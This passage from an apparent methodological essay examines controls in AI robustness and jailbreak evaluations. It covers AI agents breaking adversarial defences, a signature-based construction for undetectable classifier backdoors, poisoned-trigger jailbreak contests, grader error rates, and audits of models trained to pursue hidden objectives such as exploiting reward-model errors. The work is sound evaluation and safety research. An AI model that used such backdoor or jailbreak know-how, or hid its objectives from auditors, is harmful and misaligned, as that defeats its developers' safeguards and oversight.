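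The method of planting also matters. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* compared three tools on Defects4J, a public collection of real Java faults. Mutants from IBIR, which plants faults based on bug reports, led to tests that revealed about 90% of the real faults, compared with 74% for μBERT, which uses a language model, and 73% for PIT, which applies fixed rules. But IBIR produced about twice as many mutants as PIT and more than six times as many as μBERT, which may partly explain its lead.

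The evidence from fuzzing is less encouraging. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs until one makes it crash. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues studied whether synthetic bugs, which a tool injects into a program, are as hard to find as organic bugs, which programmers introduce by accident. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many synthetic bugs but none of the 50 known organic bugs in the same programs. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the synthetic bugs lay closer to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily. Bugs from newer injection tools were harder to find, but still much easier than organic ones.

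An adversarial attack is more like a fuzzer than a test suite. A test suite that executes the faulty line only has to detect a wrong result, while a fuzzer or an attack must first find an input that triggers the fault. The fuzzing result is therefore probably the better guide to planted adversarial examples, and it suggests that an attack could pass controls many times without finding a single natural weakness. The binarization test has the advantage that the evaluator can adjust how hard the planted example is to find, but a planted example as rare as a natural one may still require a different kind of search.

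One remedy is to plant faults that imitate real ones more closely. *FixReverter* (2022) describes a tool that looks for code that resembles fixes for known security bugs and undoes it. The tool injected nearly 8,000 bugs into ten programs, and five fuzzers together reported 219 of them. In 19% of those cases, only one fuzzer found the bug, so a comparison based on a few bugs could easily have favoured the wrong fuzzer. The closest equivalent in robustness testing is a published defence that others have broken, because nobody designed its weakness to be found.

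### Simplified defences and real ones

A hand-built control usually has shorter code and fewer distracting parts than a real defence. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published a self-study course at Google on breaking defences, in which readers attack simple reimplementations of defences from the literature. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used 24 of these exercises to measure how much easier simplified targets are to attack.

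Carlini and colleagues compared the exercises with 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers. The attackers were agents, language models that can run code, read the result and decide what to do next. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return versions of the images altered by no more than a set amount. An agent broke a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half of what it was on clean images. In the March 2025 preprint, the agent that did best on the exercises did worse on the real defences than a newer agent. The version published that July added stronger agents.

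| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | March 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% | March 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | July 2025 |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% | July 2025 |

The reversal between the two Sonnet models is less certain than the percentages suggest. The older model succeeded on 18 exercises and the newer one on 13. On real defences, the newer model broke 11, but the preprint gives conflicting figures for the older one, with 13% in the abstract, 6 of 51 in one passage and 9 of 51 in a caption. With so few defences, even a gap of 11 to 6 could arise by chance. The July abstract instead emphasises that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real defences. Both comparisons imply that results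 on simplified targets can be a poor guide to which attacker will do better on real ones.

The size of the overall gap is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues split the work into four stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each:

- It ran the defence correctly on an image for 31.
- It obtained gradients for 22.
- It carried out a successful one-step attack on 13.
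- It carried out a successful PGD attack on 11.

The agent failed on 29 defences before it obtained gradients, including 20 that it couldn't run correctly. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in it. Once Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gradients, it broke 11 of 22 real defences (50%), close to its 54% on the exercises. The defences that yielded gradients were probably the easier ones, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that much of the gap came from old and complicated code and that harder-to-find weaknesses may account for only part of it.

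The real set also includes several versions of adversarial training, the family of defences that has held up best. On TRADES, a well-known version, the best agent lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%. This counts as a failure, but even a perfect attacker might not have got below 50%. Part of the difference between 87% and 37% may therefore reflect real robustness. The two sets also don't contain matching versions of the same defences, so the table doesn't directly show how much of the difference comes from untidy code.

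These results are weak evidence on whether a fixed attack that finds planted examples also finds natural ones. The exercises reimplement real defences with their original weaknesses, not with adversarial examples planted at chosen points. The benchmark also tests agents that write a new attack for each defence, while the binarization test holds the attack constant. Because the binarization test keeps the defence's own feature extractor, its controls retain much of the untidiness that the exercises remove. The gap in *AutoAdvExBench* therefore gives more reason to doubt synthetic models that an evaluator writes from scratch than to doubt these controls.

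A few individual results do concern natural weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 85% to 2%. Only one agent, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, produced a working attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It had broken more than half of the exercises, but this attack left accuracy at 84%. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced the defense's robust accuracy to about 11%.

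The scores themselves are history, as the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published scores for models released in 2026, and the table of attack logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* has no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cyber-security tests give a more recent comparison. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, solved 73% of expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific skill in isolation. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. But that attack has 32 steps, and an attacker who succeeded at each one independently with probability 0.963 would finish only about 30% of the time:

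$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30.$$

A realistic target can therefore be harder to break just because it requires more steps, even if each step is as easy as an exercise.

### Who sets the difficulty

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend a procedure in which the evaluator uses the attack's own score to decide when to stop lowering the difficulty. This can introduce bias even if everyone is honest.

Chance alone can produce a pass if the evaluator tries often enough. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 93% of controls, just below the pass mark. With 512 controls, it needs at least 487 successes, and the probability of that in a single run is about 3.2%. If the evaluator makes ten independent attempts, with new images or new planted points each time, the probability of at least one pass is

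$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{10} \approx 28\%.$$

Lowering the difficulty between attempts raises it further.

The safeguard of comparing the score with the R-ASR works well against an attack that is no better than guessing, but less well against a mediocre one, as some hypothetical scores illustrate.

| Difficulty | Random guessing | Mediocre attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
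| High | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who stops at moderate difficulty can report a score of 0.96 against an R-ASR of 0.40, which looks like a clear gap. At high difficulty, the same attack misses almost half of the planted examples. The strong attack still finds all of them, so the high setting is fair, but an evaluator with only the mediocre attack can't know that.

In the appendix to the 2022 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues describe a different stopping rule, under which they adjusted the controls until the R-ASR was "not too high". This rule is less prone to bias because it depends only on how often random guessing succeeds, so a weak attack doesn't lead to an easier test.

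An evaluator could take this further by fixing the settings in advance:

1. Run only the random attack, on images that won't appear in the final test, and choose the first difficulty at which it succeeds on, say, fewer than 5% of the controls.
2. Write down the settings, the number of guesses, the images and the pass mark.
3. Run the real attack once on new controls and publish the score, whatever it is.

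If the control's difficulty were fixed beforehand, the chance of passing for an attack with a true success rate of 93% would stay at 3.2%. Readers would also know that nobody had picked the most flattering difficulty. However, a fixed control may be so hard that an adequate attack fails. Publishing scores at several difficulties chosen beforehand would make this easier to recognise, especially alongside a second attack's scores.

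An evaluator can tune the attack to the controls even when the settings are fixed. Repairing an attack after a poor score is often right, as it was for the teacher-guided curriculum, but an evaluator who makes many changes and keeps whatever raises the score may end up with something like the corner attack. Fresh controls for the final run protect against tuning to particular planted points, but not against an attack that exploits what all the planted points have in common, such as lying in the corners of the ball. To guard against that, the evaluator would have to plant some final examples differently, for instance well inside the ball. The result on the real defence is a further check. In the 2022 study, the repaired attack also broke the defence, which an attack that was only good at finding planted corners would probably not have done.

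### Planted weaknesses that divert an attack

The honeypot defence by Shan and co-workers depends on planted weaknesses being different from natural ones. The defender trains the network to assign a chosen class to any image containing a certain faint pattern, called a trapdoor. A gradient attack targeting that class tends to move towards the pattern, because adding it is the quickest way to lower the attack's loss. The defender records how the network's internal features respond to the trapdoor, and a detector rejects any image that causes a similar response.

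The defence had not removed the network's natural adversarial examples. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues broke it with a version of PGD that takes the detector into account. When a step towards misclassification would also make detection more likely, the attack removes the part of the step that would do so. It found images that the network misclassified and the detector accepted.

An attack that finds trapdoors easily can thus miss the examples that defeat the defence. The planted weakness was easier to find than the natural ones and lay in a different direction, so the earlier attacks were useless against the defence but would have scored high if an evaluator had measured how often they reached the planted weakness.

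The binarization test avoids some of this problem because it removes the original classes, so the attack can't find one of the defence's old errors instead of the planted one. When someone plants a weakness in a complete working model, perhaps by training it further, the attack can find either kind. They should save the images that the attack produces and check whether they contain the planted pattern. They could then report natural and planted errors separately, and wouldn't mistake an attack that finds only planted errors for one that can also find natural ones.

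### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a stricter limit on what testing can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and adds a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can then change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. The customer tests the classifier and finds nothing wrong.

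Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. For example, a company could backdoor a classifier of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 eight-bit colour values. The company reserves the lowest bit of 512 of these values for a signature and treats the rest of the image as the message. The backdoored classifier gives a wrong answer if the 512 bits are a valid signature of the rest, and otherwise gives the same answer as an honest classifier.

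Changing the lowest bit moves a colour value by at most one of its 255 steps, far less than the usual limit of eight. The company can sign any image, so every image has an adversarial example very close to it. An attacker without the key would have to forge a signature, which for a common 512-bit scheme takes about $2^{128}$ operations. PGD doesn't help, even with more restarts, because no gradient leads to a valid signature.

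Let $h$ be the honest classifier and $\tilde{h}$ the one with the backdoor. Let $T$ be any efficient test that can only send inputs and read the answers, and write $T = 1$ if it reports a problem. The theorem gives

$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is the length of the key and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. The result assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

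If $h$ is robust and nearly always passes a test, $\tilde{h}$ must also nearly always pass it, even though $\tilde{h}$ has an adversarial example for every input. In Kaur's likelihood ratio, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are practically equal for this pair of models, so a failed attack has a ratio of about 1 and is practically no evidence against the backdoor.

A positive control can't change this. If the evaluator planted an example in the last layer of $\tilde{h}$ and the attack found it, the evaluator could correctly conclude that the attack can handle the feature extractor, but the attack would still miss the backdoor. A control only tests for kinds of weakness that the evaluator can plant and the attack can search for. Finding the backdoor would require forging a signature, which no efficient attack can do.

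Someone who can inspect the classifier's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, whose backdoor is undetectable even under full inspection, but only for particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest company draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction. Without the secret, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from ordinary random weights, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That assumption rests on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

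This second result also limits robustness certificates. An efficient method that often certified honestly trained networks of this type as robust, and never certified a vulnerable one, could distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones. The theorem rules out such a method whenever the backdoor's changes to the input fall within the certified distance. It doesn't rule out certificates for networks trained in other ways, or complete verifiers that may take exponential time.

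The theorems concern a trainer who deliberately hides a weakness. They don't show that honestly built defences contain weaknesses of this kind, and the thirteen broken defences in the 2022 study failed for much more ordinary reasons, such as unfrozen batch statistics. Developers who evaluate their own model face little risk from a cryptographic backdoor unless they got the model, or the random numbers used to train it, from someone they don't trust. A customer can also disable some backdoors without detecting them. For example, randomising the lowest bit of every colour value before classification would destroy the signatures in the invented classifier and hardly change the picture.

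## Controls in jailbreak evaluations of language models

In a jailbreak evaluation, testers try to get a language model to give harmful help that its developer wants it to withhold. Jailbreaks are harder to check than attacks on image classifiers, where a program can read the label and measure how far the picture has changed. A jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is both harmful and useful, and evaluators usually leave that decision to a grader, often another language model. Attackers may also send any text, rather than having to stay within an ε-ball, and an ordinary evaluation has no planted prompt that evaluators could use to prove that an attack missed something.

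A failed jailbreak has more possible explanations than a failed image attack. In both cases, the defense may have held or the attacker may have searched badly. A jailbreak can also fail because the model doesn't know the answer, or appear to fail because the grader missed a harmful answer.

### A model without safeguards

Some developers keep helpful-only models, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes as trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. Such a model can serve as a positive control for the questions in a jailbreak evaluation. If it can't answer a harmful question, a failed jailbreak using that question is no evidence that the protected model's safeguards work.

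Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers, separate models that screen the prompts and answers of a protected model. They graded answers with a rubric, a list of points that a detailed harmful answer would contain. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, grade their successor system the same way. Let $s_0$ be the rubric score of a model without safeguards and $s$ the score of the jailbroken answer. The jailbreak succeeds on that question if

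$$s \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_0.$$

If the model without safeguards scores 10 of the 12 points on a rubric, a jailbroken answer needs five. If it scores only two, the jailbroken answer needs one, which a harmless general answer might earn. If it scores zero, even a refusal satisfies the inequality. The rule is therefore informative only for questions that the model without safeguards answers well, and a report would be easier to judge if it gave $s_0$ for each question.

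Setting the threshold at half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers also affects the result. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Their testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of testing, no report contained answers to all ten with half the detail of the unrestricted model's. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no tester had answered more than six.

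Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. They compared four systems, each protecting a version of Claude.

| Safeguards | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
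| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Classifier plus a monitor of the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

In the third row, the bounty programme missed a vulnerability. None of its testers found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The reference model couldn't have revealed this failure because it answers harmful questions without being attacked. Its success shows that the questions have answers and that the grader recognises them, but not how well people searched for jailbreaks.

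Using a model without safeguards as a control validates the grader only for plainly written answers, but a jailbroken answer may be in another language or an unusual format. Sharma and colleagues show the grader correctly scoring one answer in French. To test the grader on more such answers, an evaluator could also run each successful jailbreak on the model without safeguards. If the model's score dropped, either the jailbreak made its answers worse or the grader scored them wrongly, and a human reader could tell which.

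Outside evaluators usually can't get an unprotected version of a commercial model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rubrics were built from ten of this copy's answers to each of 360 harmful requests. These answers show that some model can answer the requests, but not that the model under test can. A correct answer may also miss many points on the rubric if it uses a different method from DeepSeek's.

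### A planted trigger tests the search

Organisers can test the search for jailbreaks by training a model to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. They then know that a universal jailbreak exists and what it is, much as the binarization test guarantees that an adversarial example exists.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest built on deliberately broken models. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, to refuse harmful requests. They also poisoned 25% of the training data so that each copy learned to comply when its own trigger followed the request. Entrants received the five models and submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or word fragments) for each, aiming to make its answers as harmful as possible. A reward model, trained on the same data without the poison, scored the answers to 2,300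 private test questions, giving lower scores to more harmful answers.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Winning entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| Sum | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

The planted triggers lowered the total by 49.8 points. The winning entry achieved 91% of that drop and the second-place entry 84%, but six of the twelve entries achieved less than half of it. The second-place team found model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's trigger except for its final exclamation mark.

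Rando and colleagues also tried five random strings on each model, which serves the same purpose as random guessing in the binarization test. Random strings achieved 2% of the planted trigger's effect on model 2 and 30% on model 4. A mediocre search would therefore have looked much better on model 4, so anyone using these models as controls should compare an attack's results with those of random strings on the same model.

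The winning string for model 4 produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, and the two shared no tokens. The search had therefore found a weakness that the organisers hadn't planted.

An earlier contest separated planted from unplanted weaknesses more clearly. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), members of a winning team, describe it in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. The organisers had trained models to produce 100 specific outputs, each in response to ten secret prompts. The best teams could make the models produce nearly all of the outputs. But on a measure of similarity to the secret prompts, nobody scored above 17%, and random text scored about 14% to 16%. An evaluator who required the planted prompts would therefore have failed every team, including those whose search worked when judged by outputs alone. The outputs matter more in a jailbreak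 evaluation, since an attacker doesn't care which prompt works.

The 2024 models may also have been unusually easy to search. All five came from the same base model, so the two best teams compared them to find the tokens whose internal representations differed most, which were likely to belong to a trigger. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. They also note that poisoning 5% of the data is enough to plant a working trigger, and they leave open whether the entrants' methods would work at that rate. A method that relies on detecting traces of the planting may be useless for finding ordinary jailbreaks, which leave no such traces.

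The five models also had no external classifiers. Classifiers provide much of the protection in current commercial systems, so a search could pass the test on these models and still fail against a deployed system. A closer equivalent of the binarization test would keep the deployed system's classifiers and plant a weakness that gets past them as well. Only the system's developer could build this control, for example by training the classifiers to ignore requests that contain a secret phrase.

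Outsiders can instead use a commercial model that others have already jailbroken as a control. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four models with the same 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five fields. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for the two weaker models show that the attack code worked and that the grader could detect successful jailbreaks.

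However, the weaker models lacked some of the stronger ones' obstacles. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's interface blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 produced an answer. The interfaces for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. But for biology, the interfaces of all four models blocked at least 80% of the requests, and the attacks produced no universal jailbreak for any of them. So the weaker models don't show that these attacks could have succeeded against the kind of screening that protected Claude Fable 5. Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they say that passing doesn't guarantee security.

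### False breaks and the grader

In a jailbreak evaluation, a false break usually means that the grader accepted an answer that wasn't useful to the attacker.

Early studies often counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. Souly and co-workers criticised this practice in "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" (2024). An empty jailbreak makes the model comply but yields an answer of little use. Souly and co-workers proposed a grader that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and they found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable.

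Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with harmless questions, which the model has no reason to refuse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak, and 32.3% with another. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and about 15% under the second. This test is another useful control because it separates the damage done by a jailbreak from the effect of the safeguards.

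The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports one of the more detailed checks of a grader. Its grader combined three automatic evaluators, which scored how far the answer complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the rubric it covered. An attempt counted as successful only if all three scores reached a threshold. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand. The grader's verdicts matched the final labels on 89% of them. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

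| Field | Failed attempts wrongly accepted | Successful attempts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |

The rate for chemical threats stands out, but it rests on five errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3% to 16.5%.

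The overall rates are less certain than they look because the researchers reviewed the first human labels only where the grader disagreed with them. They reviewed all 84 such cases and changed 18 labels to match the grader. The reviewers didn't know the earlier verdicts, which is good practice, but a review limited to disagreements could only make the grader look better.

The sample was also deliberately unrepresentative. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of attempts that the grader had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected attempts, 58 (28%) had actually succeeded. Of the 194 accepted ones, 6 (3%) had failed. If the grader accepts only a fifth of all attempts and these two shares stay the same, it misses

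$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.28}{0.8 \times 0.28 + 0.2 \times 0.97} \approx 54\%$$

of the successful attempts, more than twice the reported rate. By the same calculation, it wrongly accepts only about 1% of the failed ones.

Finally, the check could not measure how often jailbreaks were missed on the most robust models, because the final labels contained no successes among the 100 sampled attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 or the 100 on GPT-5.5. A missed jailbreak would matter most on models like these, since a single one could overturn the conclusion that the safeguards held.

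A high miss rate can also hide a universal jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak worked on all 72 requests in a field. With a miss rate of 23.6%, the grader would accept about 55 answers, barely more than the 54 needed for the jailbreak to count as universal. With the 33% measured for biology, it would accept only about 48. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, because ten jailbreaks did reach the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks in the four main models is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but argue that this wouldn't change the ranking of the models.

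Their labels don't show whether the accepted answers were correct. The labellers weren't experts in chemistry or biology, and their instructions required only that an answer be specific enough for an expert to check. The 2.3% therefore leaves out answers that look dangerous but wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues cite recent research finding that jailbreaks do less damage to more capable models, and plan to assess accuracy more fully in later editions.

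In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a negative control for graders from 154 answers, taken from experiments in which models had chosen to give a wrong answer instead of refusing. A grader that counts only workable answers as jailbreaks should reject nearly all of these. StrongREJECT, the improved grader of 2024, accepted 95.5%. A language model simply asked to judge the answers accepted 57.8%, or 57.1% with web search. Wu and colleagues' own grader, SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, checks each against web sources and then checks their order, accepted 42.2%. Nobody verified that each answer was wrong, so some of those acceptances may have been correct.

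A second control tested whether graders detect steps in the wrong order. It used 137 ordinary how-to guides, each in three versions: the original order, another valid order, and an order that broke at least one dependency, for example by using a part before making it. A good grader should change its verdict only for the third version. The results below show how often verdicts changed among the guides that each grader accepted in their original order.

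| Grader | Accepted in original order | Changed verdict for another valid order | Changed verdict for an invalid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 136 of 137 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Language model with web search | 60 of 137 | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| SEAV | 136 of 137 | 9.6% | 61.0% |

The language model with web search noticed invalid orders more often than SEAV, but it also rejected more than half of the guides in their original order. Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. In three of the four, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes. SEAV may still be too lenient, since it accepts many deliberately false answers, but it may also reject some workable answers that its web searches fail to confirm.

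Wu and colleagues accept that a model which complies with a harmful request has broken its developer's policy even if the answer is wrong. An evaluator therefore has reason to discard wrong answers when testing whether an attacker gained real help, but not when counting policy violations.

### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the grader accepts an answer. Researchers often rank attacks or models by these rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such a comparison is sound if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and estimate them accurately ("measurement validity").

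Their main example of incoherence is a paper by Huang and co-workers, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. The older method produced a single answer. For a request that yields a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, the chance that at least one of 392 independent answers succeeds is

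$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

Such a request thus counts as an almost certain success for one method and an almost certain failure for the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to LLaMA-2 7B, drew 50 answers to each with increased randomness, and counted a request as successful if the grader judged any of its answers a success. This worked for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different graders, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition.

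Another problem was that many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. Between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the political activities category and found that only one clearly asked for something the developer's policy forbade. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Evaluators can find this problem quickly by testing the requests without a jailbreak. In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, by contrast, only 17 of 1,440 combinations of model and request yielded an accepted answer in ten tries without a jailbreak, and 15 of those were for Grok 4.5.

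Even with good requests and equal numbers of attempts, a grader can make equally safe models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

$$m = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60%, for instance if $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ for one system and $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ for the other. Such differences occur in practice. An earlier study found that two common graders often mistook one kind of safe answer by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

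Shared controls could repair this part of the problem. If evaluators had human-labelled answers from every system, they could estimate $t$ and $f$ for each and solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

Both systems in the example then come out at 0.5. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each attack. A shared model without safeguards would also help show which requests have a useful answer. A shared set of vulnerable models would show whether two teams' attacks are similarly strong. It would also provide the success rates on known vulnerable models that Kaur wants laboratories to publish.

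Controls can't make two rates comparable if the rates measure different things. Two teams could use the same reference model, grader and planted triggers, but one could count the best of 392 answers and the other a single answer. They could also choose requests from different fields or give the attacker different amounts of time. The teams would have to agree on these choices beforehand or record every attempt in enough detail for someone to recalculate the rates later.

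The results table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how hard it is to compare systems across jailbreak evaluations, even within one company. The half-score rule stayed the same, but before testing the third system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their rubrics, and changed the rewards. The protected model also changed over the four campaigns, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Better-informed testers should find more vulnerabilities, so some of these changes probably make the later systems' results more impressive. The effect of the new questions is unknown.

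The counts are also small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries are independent, the chance of seeing no more than one is

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 12\%.$$

The last system's lower rate could therefore be partly due to luck. The comparison would be stronger if the same testers had attacked the old and new systems side by side with the same questions, using the old system as a control for the testers' skill.

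### Hidden behaviours planted to test audits

Auditors look for unwanted behaviour that nobody has specified in advance, so they need a different kind of positive control. Marks and co-workers at Anthropic described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models used to train it, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what to look for. Three teams found this hidden objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked directly. With that many controls, researchers can compare auditing tools by how often they lead to a correct finding.

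The main objection, as with synthetic bugs in software, is that a flaw trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that an auditor learns to recognise, as the entrants in the 2024 competition did with the triggers. *AuditBench* provides some evidence that the method of planting matters, because behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and additional training against confession made them harder still. But in the 2023 competition, the planted prompts were much harder to find than other prompts with the same effect. Auditors can't yet say which planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones, because that would require a collection of natural flaws discovered by other means, like the broken defences that researchers can use as controls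 for image attacks.
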